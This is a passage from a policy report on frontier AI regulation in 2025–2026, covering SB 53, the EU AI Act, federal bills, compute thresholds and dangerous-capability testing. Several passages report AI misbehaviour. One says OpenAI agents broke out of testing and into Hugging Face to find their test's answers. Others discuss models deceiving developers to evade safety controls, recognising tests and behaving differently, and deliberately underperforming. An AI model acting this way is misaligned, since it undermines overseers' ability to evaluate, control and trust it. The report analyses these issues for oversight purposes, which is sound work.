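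Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which doesn't require audits. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. About every three months, they must send the office a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models.

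Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of these duties, although employees can sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for these companies, equal to 0.005 percent of annual revenue for one that takes in $20 billion. Because the heavier duties depend on revenue, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little does not have to publish a plan.

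New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027, so its effects can't be judged yet. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 to make developers of the largest models more open and accountable. That bill is only months old, so it is also too early to judge.

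Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with who should do the checking. Under SB 813, which resembled Ball's plan, private bodies would have certified developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither became law that year. Wiener expects audits may return to California law under the next governor.

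### The first year under SB 53

In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge his law. That same week the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it.

OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and had rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company's published safety plan called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that its plan required the safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at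 the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

SB 53 lets a company write its own plan and then makes that plan binding. A precise plan therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, and every company's lawyers will have learned this from the Codex dispute. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called a violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: a company must adopt a plan, but it can choose what the plan says and change it when it needs to, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

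The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test of SB 53. The law was in force and OpenAI had a published plan when the attack happened. That alone does not show that the law failed, since its purpose is to inform the government. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack under the law. Loss of control counts as a critical incident if it results in death or injury, and the attack injured nobody. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, and a prosecutor might argue that it applied. OpenAI made the attack public on 21 July anyway.

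A license for release would have done no better, because OpenAI was still testing the model. The rule would have had to cover development too. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, along with stronger security, although it had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). An executive at an AI control company warned that this could make it harder for smaller developers to compete, but also thought the protections might be necessary.

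### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He claims that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both kinds of claim are much older than SB 53. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified.

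The case is good evidence for the argument that existing law could reach AI developers, at least as far as getting them into court. A public nuisance claim does not require 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it could cost OpenAI much more than a $1 million fine. But no judge has ruled yet. If the case goes ahead, a San Francisco court may have to decide what counts as adequate security for testing a frontier model. Ball objected that lawsuits would leave such standards to judges without expertise.

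Disclosure may still have helped Bonta. Part of his case is that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive, and a law that makes companies publish such promises lets prosecutors compare them with the companies' conduct. But disclosure gave him less than he needed. His office had served a subpoena in September, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported the office's complaint that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. Fifteen states had also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

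### Europe's power to inspect

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists as biological and other weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

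Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also evaluate a model before release and restrict its access to the market. This power is strong but weaker than a license, because a developer may release a model without asking and officials must act to stop it.

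The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026 (on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

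The other set went to more than 30 companies that, a year after the duty to publish summaries of their training data began, had not published them and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Some may still have had time, because the act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Requests of this kind come before formal proceedings, and in early December the lawyer Mätzler was still drawing his lessons for developers from the August letters.

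Before the powers took effect, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French safety organization, predicted that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that she wanted the Commission to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. Enforcement also provokes political opposition. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies.

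The EU has also shown that legislators can change course, which bears on Dickinson's warning that governments rarely manage to change a bad rule. In 2026 it had to pass a second law to amend the AI Act, before some of the act's main provisions had taken effect. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original date.

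### Have companies left?

People who expect regulation to do harm often predict that developers will move away or stop offering their products. In 1a3orn's story, for example, researchers leave for less careful countries. This has not happened in California so far. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times.

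The newspaper says this was about 90 percent of the national total and three times what all other states combined received. These figures conflict, since 90 percent would be nine times the rest. But by either figure, the $183 billion California's other AI companies received was more than every other state's total.

This is evidence against an exodus in the first months of SB 53, but it shows little else. Investors might have put in even more money without the law. The law is also mild, and its heaviest duties apply to a handful of companies that could easily afford them. California never enacted the stricter SB 1047, so nobody knows whether the predictions about it were right.

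The record on withdrawals in Europe is mixed. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its main difficulty at the time was with privacy law, and the AI Act's duties for such models had not yet taken effect. In 2025 Meta also refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they comply with the act. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the act, and its refusal does not mean it is withdrawing from the market.

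The Digital SME Alliance, a European trade group for small and medium-sized technology companies, complained that there was too little enforcement. After the Hugging Face attack, it said that "Europe's response to it has been silence." Small companies buy AI models as well as build them, and they can be victims of attacks.

### Washington against the states

Congress did not replace Biden's order with a law. In the summer of 2025 Republicans instead tried to use a large budget bill to ban state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, in that year's defense bill, also failed.

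Trump then turned to an executive order. On 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimated that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

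The administration also opposed individual bills. In Utah a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a law with the same 10^26 and $500 million revenue thresholds as California's. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican for a state senate seat with 69.5 percent of the vote. The fight over state laws therefore does not simply follow party lines.

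In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a compromise, a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have faced independent audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling." A federal ceiling prevents states from passing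 stricter laws, which a federal floor would allow.

### Two federal bills with power to stop a model

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is the closest Congress has come to the licensing Altman proposed. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to give the Energy Department whatever it requested for its testing program, including code, training data and weights. Releasing such a model without taking part in the program would be illegal, even if the weights were open. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the program as a way to find out what rules are needed. Within 360 days, the department would have to propose a permanent system, which might include licenses. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

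Ball called the bill a veto point, but in this first stage a developer would have to take the test, not necessarily pass it. The bill also partly addresses the complaint that nobody yet knows what a license should require. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and member of the group that proposed adverse event reporting, said testing before release was important but not enough, and wanted incident reports as well.

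Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. The bill places more duties on larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also follow a published safety plan and pay for an annual audit. For a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed private organization assesses the developer continuously and must alert the government within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

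The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. If the developer objected, the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas in drug approval the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. The bill would also let officials raise its thresholds by rule.

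As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the three fields it covers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version, but not the full text. The new version would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require more incident reporting, along with disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cited a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

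That was the position on 1 December. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte still hoped in September for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce this one again. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but would need some to end a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 votes, or to override a veto.

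Trump could veto it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported that on 14 September Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Two weeks later he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but courts cannot enforce those promises.

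### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill in the autumn. It uses much of California's language and many of the FRONTIER Act's ideas, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. No other agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, according to Baker Botts.

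After the draft leaked, many supporters of regulation attacked it as too weak. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, judged it weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the government had to be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, as it had already improvised with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He also objected that the draft kept California's definition of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so an attack like it would not meet the standard for blocking a model. Each developer would also choose its own evaluator, on whom the government might then depend.

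Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft was an early text for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and would make developers report a model that broke out of its test environment and got into outside systems. That reporting requirement would close the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Cimino agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody would ever use the power to block, and he promised to narrow the clause that overrides state laws.

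The leaked text only partly supports the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted licensing to keep out rivals would not write a bill without it, or exempt every developer below $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending. But the draft would have spared Anthropic stricter state laws and made its models hard to stop. That part fits Stigler's theory, since the rules would suit a large developer without shutting out small ones.

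### What the Constitution allows

A federal licensing requirement would also have to survive in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a rule that would require government approval before a developer could train or release a model. Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, concluded that courts would probably allow such a rule if Congress wrote it carefully.

The First Amendment protects speech, and American courts have sometimes treated software as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed that his code was expression. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished code that people read from object code, which only gives instructions to a machine.

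Mark and Scher think a developer's training algorithms resemble the code that people read, since engineers write and discuss them. Weights are more like object code, because nobody discusses billions of parameters one by one. So requiring a license to release weights would restrict something that courts are less likely to protect. This is a prediction, because the Bernstein decision binds no court today and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. Opponents of licensing can argue that a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so nobody can separate what it does from what it expresses. Text that a person writes with a model's help probably counts as that person's own speech.

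Even if the First Amendment does protect models, the government may sometimes require a permit. Judges are most hostile to classic prior restraints, which ban the publication of particular information. A plan to classify AI research as secret would be one, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Courts are more tolerant of permit systems with fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have similar safeguards, including time limits, expedited hearings and appeals. Courts would be more likely to strike down a licensing system that let an agency keep a developer waiting indefinitely.

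A president could not easily require licenses for AI models without Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, and no existing statute clearly authorizes one to license AI models.

Mark and Scher expect the main legal obstacle to be the slow procedure agencies must follow to write rules, more than free speech. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for each of its three main sets of rules, which is fast for a federal agency. A lawsuit could then suspend the rules for a year or more, and developers might already have trained the next generation of models by the time the rules took effect.

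## Can a regulator tell which models are dangerous?

Most of the laws and bills written since 2023 sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Legislators chose this indirect measure of danger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a dangerous ability may not show up until someone tests the finished model. A regulator needs an easy way to pick out the models that deserve attention, and then a way to find out what those models can do.

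### Counting operations

A model's weights are also called parameters. A language model learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

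Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would have the EU's extra duties, which begin at 10^25 operations, but the model would fall below the 10^26 threshold in most American measures.

Outsiders can use the rule too, if they know or can guess the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that training the Chinese model GLM-4 took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, based on the developer's announced figure of 10 trillion tokens and a guess of 200 billion parameters.

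A cloud company can check a customer's reported training computation without seeing the model, because it knows how many chips the customer used and for how long. Heim and Koessler calculated in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week does 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. A training run of that size is hard to hide from the owner of the chips, but the developer may own them itself.

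Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, but only as an initial filter. They call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk it poses. A model that crosses the threshold should be evaluated, and the developer's obligations should depend on the result. A regulator could require some precautions in the meantime, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

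### How the line ages

Developers keep finding better algorithms and data that let them train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that first took *C* operations takes *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. If *g* is 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes about 4 × 10^24 after three years. If *g* is 6, it takes about 5 × 10^23. Either way, a developer could by then build an equally capable model without reaching even the European threshold.

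| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years for what once took 10^26 | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Nobody knows which row is right. The figure of three times a year comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale and estimates about six times a year. Its range runs from 1 to 50, largely because it uses only three families of models to estimate how much extra compute improves a model.

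The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants international limits on advanced AI. MIRI found that the least compute anyone had used to match a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. This is the relevant measure for a regulator who worries about developers who follow the leaders. A newsletter post from Epoch AI reviewed the estimates and settled on a factor of ten a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. The writer cautioned that his guess might have been different on another day.

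According to the same post, small developers may gain less than these averages suggest because some inventions help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the design behind modern language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If newer inventions work like this, a group with little computing power gets only part of the benefit.

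Epoch AI's data already show the thresholds aging. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023 and scores 126 on Epoch's index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 and scores 148. The European threshold therefore covers GPT-4 but not the much more capable Kimi K2.5, unless officials add it by a separate decision. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scores 147, about the same as Kimi K2.5, but may have taken 86 times as many operations. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, may have been below the American threshold, since another speculative estimate puts it at 6.6 × 10^25 operations.

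A fixed threshold for training compute still covers the largest new models, because developers had been increasing training compute about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. This helps against dangers that nobody has seen before, if they appear first in the largest models, but much less against a known danger that smaller models have since come to pose.

Lowering the threshold every year would keep the rules in step as smaller models become dangerous, but it would also bring in more and more developers with less money. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it. Tests may show that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or hospitals and power companies may have learned to defend themselves. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on evidence, so a law that changed it on a fixed schedule could easily move it in the wrong direction.

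### Computation after training

Developers also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these changes can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They still wanted to count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually took about one percent as many operations and many companies might fine-tune the same model. The recitals of the EU's AI Act suggest counting all the work that improves a model before release.

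That choice made little difference in 2024. It may matter more for reasoning models, which developers train further to work through a problem before answering. But companies publish so little about this extra training that Epoch AI's reviewer could not identify a trend.

Running a model also takes computation, and a model that fails a problem at its first attempt may solve it if it can think for longer or try a hundred times. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in the EU's act, Biden's order and British policy all leave out this computation. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model given enough computation when it runs.

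Ansari didn't measure those numbers, but *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides some direct evidence of the effect. In April 2026, AISI let Anthropic's model use up to 100 million tokens in a simulated cyberattack. The model's results kept improving up to that limit, and AISI expected them to improve beyond it.

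AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that such a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who cannot afford to train a better model can still pay for many extra attempts.

### Revenue, spending and capability

Revenue is easier to verify than compute because accountants already check it, and it shows roughly which companies can afford to comply. But it measures the company rather than the model, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue avoids the heavier duties, as it does under California's SB 53.

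A spending threshold would cover that laboratory. But developers who find cheaper methods fall below it, just as they fall below a compute threshold. A spending threshold also requires rules about what counts as spending on AI, and a large company with many divisions has some freedom in how it assigns its costs.

A threshold based on capability, which Altman preferred in 2023, would measure the danger most directly. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training it. A regulator could therefore use such a threshold to decide whether a model may go on sale, but not who needs permission to start training. The number of users, which Marcus proposed as a measure in 2023, is known only after a model's release.

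Legislators can combine these measures by applying a duty to developers that exceed all of the thresholds or just one. If a duty applies only to developers above both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, it misses any dangerous model whose developer is below either threshold. If it applies to developers above either threshold, it covers more dangerous models, but also companies with high sales and modest models. For their heavier duties, the American laws mostly require developers to exceed every threshold, which spares small companies but leaves larger gaps in coverage.

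### How much time would a license buy?

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* predicted that a license requirement would bring a delay of a few years at most. The prediction rested partly on Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that Falcon, one of the best open-source models of 2023, had cost less than $1 million to train. By their own figures, Falcon used 384 A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, and Amazon charged $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour. Before any bulk discount, training therefore cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and was under $1 million only at the lowest price.

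Falcon was also far from the frontier. Its chips could have done at most 6 × 10^23 operations in 60 days, and the estimate for Grok 4 is about 800 times that. At Falcon's lowest possible price per operation, Grok 4 would have cost about $640 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, which would lower the cost to roughly $380 million by 2025. This rough calculation rests on a speculative figure, but it fits the trend in *Certified Safe*, which put the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million and forecast a $1 billion model by 2027. The best new models have become more expensive to build, even though matching an old one gets cheaper each year.

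Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a "few years" still looks reasonable for a criminal group that has to train its own model. If a dangerous model costs $500 million to train and the group has $1 million, the cost must fall by a factor of 500. If efficiency triples and computing gets 1.3 times cheaper every year, this takes about four and a half years. If efficiency improves tenfold every year instead, it takes about two and a half.

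But the group doesn't have to train anything if it can wait several months for a company to publish the weights of an equally good model. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in general capability. In hacking, AISI found in July that they were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay in hacking at six to seven months. The two organizations used different tests, so the later estimate does not necessarily mean the gap had started to widen again.

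The lag also depends on which skills people measure. AISI warned that its result doesn't show the lag for other capabilities. It also warned that open-weight developers might not match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring as quickly as they matched earlier jumps.

These lags arose without a license, so they aren't evidence of how much delay a license would add. A license that let a regulator stop dangerous releases would lengthen the delay only if it covered the developers who publish the best open weights. As long as one capable company is free to publish, the delay is a few months even if the others hold back.

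### Developers in other countries

The strongest open-weight models in these tests were Chinese. An American agency can't forbid Moonshot or Z.ai to train a model in China. European officials can restrict a model's sale but can't remove it from computers that already have a copy. Kapoor and Narayanan expected that monitoring the world's data centers would require unprecedented international cooperation.

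One case from July 2026 shows how far governments can get without that. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, which the best models did about 20 times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

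The two institutes could therefore warn people four days before the planned publication, but they had no power to delay it. Their results also suggest that domestic rules still covered the most capable hackers among the models, because the leading American ones were well ahead. (The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to see everything they could do.)

Safeguards offer little protection on a model that anyone can download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no laboratory can enforce them once the weights are released. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI asked again a few times.

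A treaty could extend the rules abroad, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, if efficiency triples each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips would need only about 1,000 two years later. If efficiency improved until one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could no longer control such models by controlling computing power, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

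Monitoring how people use models would not fill the gap. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model in use. Companies already had the basic technology for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a capable government running a model on its own machines. Cross-border enforcement is therefore most realistic now, while the most dangerous training runs still need thousands of chips in buildings that can be found.

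### What a hacking test establishes

The best-developed tests of dangerous capability are for cyberattacks. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

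A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. The improvement came without a new release. A regulator who had tested only the first version would have had outdated results within weeks, and the change would not have triggered any compute threshold.

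Success in this test shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if somebody gives it a way in. The simulation has no defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

A regulator can trust a passed test as proof that a model has a skill, but a failed test is much weaker evidence and doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will still fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A criminal who pays $85 an attempt can afford hundreds of attempts, or can give the model better tools than the testers did.

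Tests on real software are less artificial. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Real attackers can read the same fixes, so this result is easier to interpret than a score on an invented network.

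The harder problem is that models become too capable for the tests to measure. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's collection of narrower hacking tests on every attempt, even with a low token limit. AISI says that without that limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. If every leading model passes a test, a regulator can no longer use it to tell which of them is more dangerous.

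### The biology trial

Biological weapons are harder to test for, because a model that answers questions well may still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. A regulator needs to know what people can do in a laboratory with the model's help. Hong and colleagues tried to measure this in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

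This result is reassuring about the models in the trial, and it is better evidence than the one-hour MIT exercise that alarmed people in 2023. But the percentages represent only about four successes in one group and five in the other. If the language models had doubled the success rate, there would have been about ten successes against five, and chance alone produces differences of that size fairly often. The trial makes it unlikely that these models turned most novices into competent virologists, but it can't exclude a smaller effect, which would matter if millions of people had access.

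The models also dated from the middle of 2025, so newer ones were already on sale when the results came out. The trial does not show how much a model helps a trained biologist, who has less to learn but could do more with a good suggestion. A regulator could repeat the trial with more people for each new generation of models, but developers would wait many months for the results. The regulator would have to decide most cases using faster tests that only put questions to the model.

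### Long projects and models that notice the test

Amodei also wanted tests for automated AI research and for loss of human control. Research takes weeks or months, so a test has to show whether a model can keep working usefully for that long. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR said its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it estimated Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more.

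Longer tasks would help only briefly. AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon had been doubling about every four months since late 2024. If that continues, tasks would have to become eight times as long each year to keep up. A 16-hour limit would have to rise to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, after one year. Someone also has to find experts and time them on each task. AISI had only a few human timings even for its longest tasks, which take no more than 12 hours.

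Loss of control raises a different problem, because the tester wants to know what a model tends to do when nobody is checking. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The tests measured the exhaust accurately but revealed little about how much the cars polluted on the road. A language model that can recognize a test could pass in much the same way, even if nobody designed it to.

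Some models can recognize tests fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues mixed tests with records of real use and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and people managed 92. That model is now old. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test, which suggests they recognized it as a test.

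If a model recognizes that it is being tested, a regulator cannot tell from the result alone whether its good behavior is genuine. It may be, just as an honest employee may know that an inspector is visiting. Recognition matters less in a test of hacking ability, where the tester asks the model to do its best, because it affects the result only if the model deliberately does worse than it can.

### Which dangers can be tested for now

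Tests can already show that a model's cyberattack abilities are dangerous enough to need restrictions, at least when the targets are organizations with weak defenses. For biological weapons, a laboratory trial can detect whether a model gives beginners a lot of help, but it takes too long to inform most release decisions. No existing test can show how much AI research the best models could do on their own. Loss of control can appear in a test, as it did at OpenAI in July, but a model that behaves well in every test may still behave differently outside them.

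A bad result would therefore often give a regulator good evidence for blocking a model, but good results would be much weaker evidence for licensing one, and almost no evidence that humans could keep control of it.

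## Do the rules keep out smaller and open developers?

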